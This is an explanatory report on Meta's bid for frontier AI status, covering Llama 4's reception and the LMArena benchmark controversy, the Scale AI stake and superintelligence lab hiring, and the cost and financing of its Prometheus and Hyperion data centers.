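# Meta's attempt to buy a place at the AI frontier

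## Meta's open Llama models and the poor reception of Llama 4

Meta Platforms owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns most of its revenue from advertising, and since 2023 has also been a large developer of AI language models. Anyone could download its best-known models, the Llama series, for free. The fourth generation, Llama 4, was released in April 2025 and was poorly received. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, hired Scale's chief executive and researchers from rival laboratories, and began building data centers that draw gigawatts (billions of watts) of power. Meta is betting that spending on this scale can put it among the leading AI developers.

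A frontier model is one whose abilities are at or close to the best publicly available at the time. For a company, being at the frontier can mean at least three things: its models score near the leader's, it is the leader, or it produces the ideas that other laboratories follow, as Google did in 2017 with the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. A company with enough compute (the computing power that trains and runs models) might get close to the leader by copying methods a few months late, without ever originating anything. Money would have to either buy research leadership (the ability to choose the right research and carry it out) or make it unnecessary.

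### Why an advertising company gave its models away

A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weights model publishes those numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the maker's products or paid interface.

Meta has usually called its releases "open source", which overstates how open they are. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, objected in July 2023 that Meta restricts how people may use Llama 2, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*. ActuIA reported that the Llama 4 license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. Very few companies are that big, and most of them compete with Meta.

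Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, gave the business case in a July 2024 post, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta had spent years building phone apps under Apple's rules, and Zuckerberg did not want its AI products to depend on a rival's platform in the same way. He argued that wide adoption would also make Meta's own tools cheaper and better, because outside developers would write software for Llama and chipmakers would tune their hardware to it. Meta had seen this happen with the server designs it published through the Open Compute Project. Meta did not sell access to models, so free weights would cost it little revenue but would undercut a company like OpenAI. Analysts cited by the Columbia Journalism Review added that Meta has no cloud-computing business like those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that an open model let it rely on those companies' clouds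 to host Llama for everyone else.

Nearly all of this depends on developers wanting the model, and they won't standardize on a mediocre one just because it is free. Zuckerberg seems to have understood that. At the time of the post, according to Entrepreneur, he predicted that the following year's Llama models, which turned out to be Llama 4, would be among the best in the industry.

Until then, the series had been going well. Meta released the first Llama to researchers in February 2023 and followed it in July with Llama 2, under a license that TechTarget describes as permissive. Llama 3 arrived in 2024, and its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, came out on the day of Zuckerberg's post. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports that this version was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or piece of a word), using up to 16,000 of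 Nvidia's H100 chips and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That total matches the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion), and is almost fifty times the compute used for the largest Llama 2. Meta therefore already had substantial compute before its problems in 2025.

### The Llama 4 release

Meta announced three models on April 5, 2025, and released two of them.

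| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Weights released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Weights released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Still in training |

The gap between "active" and "total" parameters comes from a design called a mixture of experts, which Meta had not used in a Llama model before. An ordinary, "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits some of its layers into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects which experts process each token. In Maverick's expert layers, each token goes through one expert that all tokens share and one of 128 others. The computer still has to hold all 400 billion parameters in memory, but it uses only 17 billion of them to process each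 token, so Maverick needs much less computation than a dense model of the same size.

Meta trained Maverick partly to reproduce the outputs of Behemoth, a larger model. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credits this process, called distillation, with much of Maverick's quality. Meta used 32,000 chips to train Behemoth, twice as many as for Llama 3, and prepared more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth saw all of them, the same rule of thumb gives roughly 5 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the Llama 3 figure. Meta claimed that the unfinished model already beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several science and mathematics tests, but never released it. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing and AI, writes that Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly. Its failure is a discouraging precedent for a strategy of buying more chips.

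Maverick drew attention for its score of 1417 on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. Visitors to this public leaderboard type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a model with score A should beat a model with score B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

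People could not download the model that earned that score. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", and the leaderboard listed it as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but Meta did not make clear that it had tuned this version to please human voters. LMArena complained about this on April 8, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In them, the experimental version gives long, heavily formatted answers with emoji. The leaderboard's correction for length and formatting moved it from second to fifth. LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released, which ranked 32nd by April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

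Maverick was probably better than its thirty-second place suggests. The same ranking put the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an order few programmers would have agreed with, and small differences in score separated many of the entries. On the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Maverick scored 49 points, against 50 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek V3, the Chinese open-weight model that led that comparison. These scores are not comparable with those from later versions of the index. A change in how the firm read multiple-choice answers soon raised Scout's score from 36 to 43, so differences of a few points mean little. Maverick also had fewer than half of DeepSeek's active parameters and cost as little as a tenth of GPT-4o's price. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines many tests into one score, ranks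 it 15th of the 101 models that the research group tracked at the time.

Llama 4's main weakness was handling long documents. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests how well models follow who knows what, and when, through a long narrative. The Decoder reported that at 120,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%.

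The independent tests suggest that Maverick was a cheap, decent model some way behind the best, although Meta had presented it as best in class. On a generous reading, it met the weakest definition of frontier status by scoring near the leader on some tests, but none of this evidence shows that it met a stronger one.

### Private testing, test sets and "fudged" results

Meta tested other variants on LMArena besides the experimental Maverick. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the leaderboard published in late April 2025 and covering 2 million votes and 243 models, found that LMArena let a few large companies test many unnamed variants in private and publish only the one they liked. In the run-up to Llama 4, Meta had 27 such variants on the main board and another 16 on the board for image tasks. Google had 10. The audit found none from academic laboratories.

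Leaderboard scores are noisy, so a company that enters several variants and keeps the highest score will on average get a higher score than it would from one entry, even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this on the live leaderboard. They entered the same small model twice under different names and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The margins of error for the identical pair were around 20 points either way. Noise of that size would lift the best of 27 identical entries about 20 points above their average, and real differences among the variants would add to that.

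It is unclear how much Meta gained, because the auditors could not see the scores of its private variants. Their simulation doesn't help much, since the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the claim of a 100-point gain and objects that the numbers in the original plot are unrelated to its leaderboard. Most of the auditors also worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and felt that LMArena had treated it unfairly, as they openly acknowledge. Since 38 points covered only nine places in their experiment, the fall from second to 32nd was probably due more to the tuning for voters than to lucky selection, though nobody outside Meta can tell how much each contributed.

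LMArena's main defense was that it publishes a score only for the model a company goes on to release. The programmer Simon Willison thought this missed the point, because a company that can enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw the losers has a strong incentive to game the ranking. The defense also fits the Llama 4 case badly, because the version of Maverick on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. However, no rule expressly forbade customized entries, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges, and LMArena tightened its policy only afterwards.

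A more serious charge was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions, which would make high scores a poor measure of ability. It came from someone who claimed in an online post to have resigned over the matter. According to the post, which Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reproduces, managers had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into post-training, the stages after pretraining on broad data that shape a model for particular tasks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that", and blamed the uneven results on outside services that had not yet set the models up properly. No evidence for the post's claim has come to light. Al-Dahle's explanation does not account for the difference in leaderboard scores, which came from two different models.

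The dispute resumed around New Year 2026. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a startup, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Choosing a different variant for each test is not the same as training on the answers, though headlines treated his remarks as a confession. The experimental Maverick was already a public example of choosing variants this way. LeCun may have meant that the practice went further, but his published remarks don't make this clear, and he was parting from Meta on bad terms. He also said, in passages quoted by The Decoder, that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. So when Meta recruited researchers in the summer of 2025, it was replacing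 a team that Zuckerberg no longer trusted.

### From open Llama to partly open Muse

The new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, and kept it closed. *Life After Llama*, in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, described this as a pivot away from the open-weights strategy. But Zuckerberg wrote on the day of the launch that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

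Zuckerberg returned to the subject on August 10 in a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. His 2024 post had relied heavily on the benefits of openness to Meta's business, but in the essay he argues mostly from the balance of power. He writes that "superintelligence", AI beyond human capacity, would be dangerous in the hands of one company or government but safe if everyone had it, because people and institutions would then check one another. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He rejects the idea that a laboratory could align a single system with all of humanity, because people's values conflict. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, was unconvinced, telling Fortune (2026) that Meta's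 path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment".

The lawyer example shows that wide access could even out an advantage, but not that attack and defense stay in balance everywhere. For biological weapons, Zuckerberg relies on controlling physical materials and changing course if harm appears. The argument also doesn't require open weights, because a free closed product would put the technology in everyone's hands too. The essay's commitment is correspondingly modest: Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon".

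The word "some" probably reflects a change in Meta's interests. In 2024 Meta did not sell access to its models. It now offers them to developers through its own interface, and the essay describes an auction for customers who want to pay for extra compute. Zuckerberg also writes that rivals absorb innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If Meta believes this, it has a good reason to delay publishing the weights of its best models.

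Reports conflict on which models Meta has opened since, mainly because many predate October 2026. On the day of the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it had distilled from its larger Muse models and that people can run on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its license as Apache 2.0, a standard open source license with none of Llama's limits on large companies. Meta also promised to release the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. It released them a little over nine weeks later, on October 15, under the name Muse Spark Open.

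Muse Spark 1.2 is a large mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. PyTorch, the software project that Meta founded, announced the release in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), so older descriptions of version 1.2 as closed are out of date. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions extra safety training for the open release, so the download may differ slightly from the model Meta serves to its customers. The license is more restrictive than Glimmer's, with "limited commercial terms" under which many developers, though evidently not all, may use the model for free.

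## Hiring a new research team: the Scale AI deal and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Within weeks of the Llama 4 release, Zuckerberg was asking outsiders for advice, including Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells their exchange as both men described it on a podcast in October 2026. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. His first principle was "talent density", a small team made up almost entirely of exceptional researchers, and his second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was ready to rebuild the team, but he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their laboratories. The podcast came out on the day Meta launched a new model, so this account may be simplified.

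Wang has since explained why he thinks a few people matter so much, in an interview with the podcaster David Senra that appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026). He compares AI research to digging for diamonds, where a handful of finds account for most of the value. Building a skyscraper is different, because each day's work adds a predictable amount. If research is like digging for diamonds, one exceptional researcher may be worth more than a hundred average ones, and enormous pay can make sense. Hiring would also be a gamble, because employers mostly have past discoveries to go on, and someone with one big discovery may have been partly lucky.

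### What Meta got for $14.3 billion

Wang was a 19-year-old student when he and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016. Its first business was in self-driving cars, where its workers drew boxes around pedestrians in street photos so that the software could learn to recognize them (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). Language models brought a second market, and Scale's contractors, who now include lawyers, engineers and people with doctorates, produce material that developers use to train and test their models.

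The deal, which Meta announced on June 12, 2025, valued Scale at more than $29 billion and left Wang on its board. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that the stake carries no votes. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) puts Scale's value before the deal at $13.8 billion. At that valuation, Meta's 49% would have cost about $6.8 billion, roughly $7.5 billion less than Meta paid. Some of the difference may reflect growth in Scale's business, but Meta presumably paid much of it to get Wang quickly.

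Besides Wang, Meta got about ten Scale employees, a larger commercial relationship with the company and a share in its future value, but not control. Other technology companies had already hired the leaders of AI startups without buying the startups outright: Microsoft did it with Inflection, Google with Character.AI and Amazon with Adept. Meta had another reason to avoid a takeover: the Federal Trade Commission was suing it over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, connects the form of the deal with that case. This is an inference about Meta's motives, but a reasonable one, since US rules exempt purchases of non-voting shares from the advance notice that large mergers require. A full takeover would also have ended Scale's claim to be a neutral supplier, which it needed to sell to Meta's rivals.

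That claim lost credibility anyway. A company that prepares training data can learn something about what its customers are building, and Meta now owned nearly half of Scale. Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent $150 million with it in 2024, about a sixth of Scale's revenue, and planned to spend $200 million in 2025. According to Verdict's summary of a Reuters report, Google intended to leave and was already talking to Scale's competitors. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also reportedly looking to pull back (Fortune, 2025).

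OpenAI also left Scale, but probably not because of Meta. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it had been winding the work down for months because it needed more specialized expertise than Scale could provide. That explanation is a little awkward, because OpenAI's finance chief had signaled right after the deal that the work would continue. Still, Forbes had reported the wind-down earlier, and OpenAI was already turning to newer suppliers such as Mercor, which finds experts to help develop models. Meta may have invested in Scale just as the most demanding customers were outgrowing it.

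Scale survived the deal, and its revenue rose from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025. Scale AI (2026) reported that its data business did best in the second half of the year, after the deal, and became profitable. In November 2025 its finance chief insisted that it still worked with "all the major AI labs", though he would not name customers (Newsio, 2025). These are the company's own claims, and its staffing decisions fit them only partly. Scale cut about 14% of its workforce a month after the deal. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the company cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI laboratories.

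Scale AI is moving toward custom AI applications for businesses and governments. Dina (2026) expects this work to overtake the data business within 18 months (*Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*). Wang is now Scale's chairman. Meta's purchase set the company's latest confirmed valuation, according to the Chinese financial news item *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (新浪财经, 2026), so no later deal shows whether Meta's stake has gained or lost value.

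### The new laboratory and its stated aim

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) on June 30, 2025. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) described it as a wager that unlimited capital, top talent and raw computing power would win the AI race. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, took charge of products and applied research. In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, as chief scientist. FAIR, the research division that LeCun had co-founded more than a decade earlier, became part of MSL under Rob Fergus, who had returned to Meta from Google that spring. In August Wang divided MSL into four parts: FAIR, a product group, an infrastructure group and TBD Lab, the team that trains the main models.

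Zuckerberg explained the new team's purpose on July 30 in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which Wang says he, Friedman and others helped to write. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He accused others in the industry of wanting to direct it centrally toward automating all valuable work, leaving people to live on handouts from its output. He said Meta would give each person a superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals, and he expected people to use it largely through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He also warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. More than eight months later, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model.

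The letter describes a product, personal superintelligence, and a political ideal. The product suits Meta well. Wang told Senra that AI would take over the things people have to do and leave them more time for the things they want to do, many of which already happen on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. By his figure, Meta's apps reach 3.5 billion people a day. The letter doesn't specify a research method, so the scientific direction had to come from the people Meta hired.

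### A small, flat team inside a large one

The Chinese account of the Senra interview describes an unusually flat organization, with more than 200 researchers reporting directly to Wang. Fewer than 200 people, including both model and product staff, worked on the Muse agent, an assistant app that carries out tasks for users. Wang says Meta kept other departments out of the project because products built by many teams with different aims end up incoherent.

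With 200 direct reports, Wang can't be supervising research in the ordinary sense. Meeting each person for half an hour every two weeks would take 50 hours a week. Either the researchers largely direct themselves, as Wang's account implies, or senior colleagues manage them without the title.

The team is also "small" only at its core. By August 2025 Wang oversaw thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026 Meta formed a separate unit of about 6,500 people, Applied AI, to support MSL's researchers. So Meta followed the memo's advice for the people who make the central research decisions, but employed far more people around them.

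### What Meta offered researchers

Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset* described Wang's future colleagues as "extremely expensive researchers" before the laboratory had a name. How much they cost Meta is uncertain, because none of the best-known figures came from the company.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Altman had an obvious interest in portraying Meta as desperate and his own staff as loyal. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called Altman's claim dishonest at a staff meeting. He said that only a few people in senior roles were getting offers that large, and that the totals combined several kinds of pay. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who did move from OpenAI to Meta, publicly denied that he and his colleagues had received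 such bonuses, but neither he nor Bosworth denied that some packages were very large.

Press reports give larger sums, spread over several years. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million and then accepted about $250 million over four years. Futurism ran a headline about a researcher who had declined $1 billion. According to the Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, a package that might have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description. Such a figure depends on bonuses and the performance of Meta's shares, so it is closer to a maximum than to a salary. Still, Meta was evidently paying researchers sums that companies had previously reserved for buying startups.

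### Refusals, departures and job cuts

Some of the people Meta pursued turned it down or soon left. Tulloch declined in the summer of 2025 but joined that October. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, refused to sell his new company, Safe Superintelligence, though its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta. In August 2025 WIRED reported that two recruits from OpenAI, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had gone back after less than a month. These were only two departures among dozens of hires, but they suggested that a large offer could bring researchers to Meta without making them want to stay.

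In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL, affecting FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but not TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. The cuts applied the memo's reasoning to existing employees, and favored TBD Lab, the newest group, over FAIR, which had the longest research record.

Much larger cuts followed in May 2026, when Meta laid off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), and moved another 7,000 to new AI-related work. The worst trouble came in Applied AI. In June someone interrupted an internal livestream, open to thousands of employees, to insult an executive. Three employees told WIRED that staff widely resented how Meta had assembled the unit and the drudgery required to improve its models. One called it "literally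 the gulag". *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the work included labeling data. Even Bosworth called the reorganization "atrocious".

Oddly, Meta had engineers labeling data a year after paying $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The most likely explanation is that advanced models need examples from people with real expertise, which is the reason OpenAI gave for leaving Scale. Meta employed thousands of skilled software engineers, though the ones labeling data had not chosen the work.

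Zuckerberg responded in a June 12 memo, writing, "We've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more" (Paul and Babu, 2026, *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*). He promised to look for new roles for employees Meta had reassigned to train models, and to reduce the number of people under each manager, which had reportedly reached 50 in Applied AI. He also wrote that Meta had shrunk some teams knowing it could transfer people back if it had misjudged.

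Some critics have judged the research laboratory by this episode. Tangermann (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly*, writes that the "Superintelligence Lab" had become a "soul-crushing gulag". The complaints came from the support unit, so they are little evidence of morale among the researchers Meta had recruited at such expense. But they suggest that keeping the research team small and free of routine work pushed that work onto other people, who were much less happy about it.

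### Can someone who is not a researcher lead a research laboratory?

LeCun objected to Wang personally. After the reorganization LeCun, a Turing Award winner, reported to Wang, and he left around the end of 2025. In the Financial Times interview in which he discussed the Llama 4 benchmarks, he called Wang young and inexperienced. He said that Wang learns fast and knows what he does not know, but that he had no experience of doing research and did not know what attracts researchers or puts them off.

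LeCun was not a neutral judge. He had long doubted that large language models could reason or plan more than superficially, so he would probably have clashed with anyone Zuckerberg put in charge of building better ones. But Wang agrees with him on the facts. IT之家's *Scale AI创始人汪滔谈创业管理* (2026) reports that Wang described himself as neither an AI researcher nor a product designer. He said that he had controlled every detail at Scale until waiting for his decisions slowed the company down. He could not have done that at Meta even if he had wanted to, so he concentrated on recruiting leading experts, giving them good conditions and letting them help shape the direction of research.

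According to Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), Zuckerberg deliberately chose a startup founder over a veteran researcher, betting that an outsider's urgency would succeed where the old organization had struggled. On this view, people like Zhao lead the research, and Wang's task was to bring them in. That seems plausible, but someone still has to choose when good researchers disagree about which large training run should get the chips, and a person who has never done research must rely on advisers to judge who is right.

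LeCun's remark about what attracts researchers is easier to check, because people can turn Meta down. Researchers have kept joining. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Meta hired Luke Metz, a former OpenAI researcher who, like Tulloch, had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. The layoffs, LeCun's criticism and the "gulag" headlines were public by then, so Metz presumably knew about them. It is harder to tell how much of the attraction was the money.

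## Prometheus, Hyperion and how Meta pays for them

Meta probably attracted people like Metz with computing power as well as pay. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and by the time he joined, Meta was building two enormous data centers: Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, and Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

### How a gigawatt becomes a model

Developers describe AI data centers by electrical power because power limits how many chips they can run. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers turn that power into computation. One of the systems they use, Nvidia's GB200, links 72 GPUs (the processors that do most of the computation in AI) so tightly that they act as a single processor. Each system draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so a gigawatt, minus the power needed for cooling,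 can run a little over half a million of these GPUs.

Miles of optical fiber then join the systems in several buildings into one machine. The network matters because the chips have to work in step. In pretraining, groups of chips each process their own share of the data, then exchange results and update the model together before starting the next step, so a single faulty computer can hold up all the rest. While Meta trained Muse Wonder, the model it launched in October 2026, interruptions occurred about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, which would be about every 28 minutes on a hypothetical run with 100,000 GPUs. Even so, Lee and colleagues report that useful work took up more than 85% of the time in pretraining and more than 90% in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

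The final training run uses only part of a laboratory's compute. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to decide what should go into that run, and serving a released model to users also takes chips. A bigger data center therefore lets a laboratory test more ideas, but researchers still have to choose the ideas and interpret the results.

### What works today and what Meta has only announced

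Part of Prometheus is running. Hyperion, which is planned to be much larger, was still under construction when Meta (2026) announced its expansion in July. The figures for gas plants in Ohio come from *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board* (Becker, 2026), an appeal against building more of them.

| | Prometheus | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Conversion of an ordinary data center site | New site; construction began in December 2024 |
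| Full plan | About 1 million GPUs | 5 gigawatts |
| Working capacity | First phase complete; hundreds of thousands of GPUs in October 2026 | None by July 2026 |
| Power plants | Gas: 200 megawatts running, 450 approved and 500 proposed in October 2026 | Ten gas plants planned, seven of them awaiting a vote; also batteries and extra nuclear output |

Meta calls Prometheus "gigawatt-scale", but a million chips that each use as much power as a GB200 would need closer to two gigawatts. Even 200,000 of them would need more than the 200 megawatts from the only gas plant now running, so Prometheus presumably also takes power from the grid.

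Hyperion depends on power plants that mostly don't exist yet. Hawkins (2026), in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar*, reports that one of the plants the utility Entergy is building for the site has exceeded its original budget. Louisiana's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, plans to vote on seven more on December 16, 2026. Local groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

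### Who carries the risk at Hyperion

Meta owns 20% of Hyperion through a joint venture it formed in October 2025 with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, whose funds own the other 80%. The partners estimated that the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment would cost about $27 billion, and Blue Owl's side relied heavily on borrowed money. Meta rents the site from the venture on leases that run for four years at first, with options to extend. It has also guaranteed part of the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the site is worth less than the guaranteed amount, it owes the venture a payment, up to a cap.

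The guarantee would probably make it expensive for Meta to walk away, even though the leases are short. If it left, Meta would bear a large part of any loss on the buildings, and Blue Owl's investors and lenders would bear whatever exceeded the cap. Meta would also be left with the chips, which it buys itself. The main benefit to Meta is that it pays for the buildings gradually, as rent. The deal predates the expansion to five gigawatts, so its $27 billion relates to the earlier plan for a site of more than two gigawatts.

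Entergy's other customers could be exposed too, because gas plants can run for decades and Meta might not stay that long. Alford and Jacobs (2026), in *'LaPolitics': Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*, report that opposition is growing among landowners and environmentalists. Meta says that it pays the full cost of the energy and infrastructure it uses, and that its latest agreement with Entergy will save other customers more than $2 billion over 20 years. Outsiders have trouble checking this. In August 2026 an independent judge recommended letting opponents subpoena information on the project's jobs and power demand, but the commission rejected the recommendation three to one, as McEwen (2026) reports in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*.

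The other local argument is about tax. In late 2024 Louisiana exempted data centers built before 2029 from sales tax for 20 years. Susan Bourgeois, the state's economic development secretary, has said that Meta would not have considered Louisiana otherwise (Lake, 2026, *Meta's AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion*). Meta still pays a 1% local sales tax, and it spends so much that this tax alone paid for bonuses of more than $50,000 for some teachers. Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* puts Meta's total tax payments at tens of millions of dollars a year. Meanwhile rents have risen sharply, and some landlords have tried to evict tenants as construction workers arrive. Some of the Democrats who voted for the exemption now regret it (Mckendry, 2026, *Louisiana Democrats helped bring Meta to the state. Some regret their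 votes*).

### The price of a gigawatt

In October 2026 Zuckerberg said that one gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and about $15 billion a year to run, as Wallace (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms*. At those prices, Hyperion's five gigawatts would cost $250 billion to $300 billion to build and $75 billion a year to run. The $14.3 billion that Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI would build about a quarter of one gigawatt. Meta's researchers are extraordinarily expensive, but they cost far less than the data centers they use. Deitke's reported $250 million package would build about half a percent of one gigawatt.

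Meta's announcement puts the cost of all of Hyperion at "more than $50 billion", a fifth or less of Zuckerberg's estimate. The most likely explanation is that Meta left out most of the chips. Its figure is about $10 billion a gigawatt, close to the $9 billion that Collins (2026), in *Meta announces its first data center in Canada*, gives for a one-gigawatt site in Alberta. Gerke, in *Hyperion-Campus*, puts the full cost of Hyperion above $250 billion, which agrees with Zuckerberg's estimate. If this reading is right, the buildings and their supporting equipment make up roughly a fifth of the cost and the computers inside the rest.

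Most of the $15 billion running cost must be for something other than electricity. A gigawatt used around the clock comes to 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $600 million at $70 each. The rest may include the chips' loss of value as they age, in which case adding the running cost to the construction cost would count the chips twice.

### Spending more cash than the business brings in

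Meta's capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived assets, was $72.2 billion in 2025, according to Witman. In January 2026 Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. It raised the top of the range to $145 billion in April, and the bottom to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October. The middle of the October range is nearly double the 2025 total. These figures exclude much of what the joint venture spends on Hyperion's buildings, because that spending appears in Meta's accounts as rent.

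Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion. Capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, or 54% of revenue. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion over the same period, which more than accounts for the fall. A $10 billion charge for a settlement over the safety of young users hurt profit badly, but it probably had much less effect on cash because Meta will make the payments over a decade.

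Meta is profitable enough to absorb one quarter of slightly negative cash flow, but it is already looking for money elsewhere. It plans to shift investment away from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business, and to create a new class of stock. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta intends to appeal but may still have to pay it.

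Spending is unlikely to ease in 2027. Melissa Otto, an S&P Global analyst whom Gerut cites, expects capital expenditure on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's spending grew at the same rate, it would rise from $140 billion to more than $210 billion, though this is an extrapolation, not a forecast from Meta.

### Is it worse to build too late than too much?

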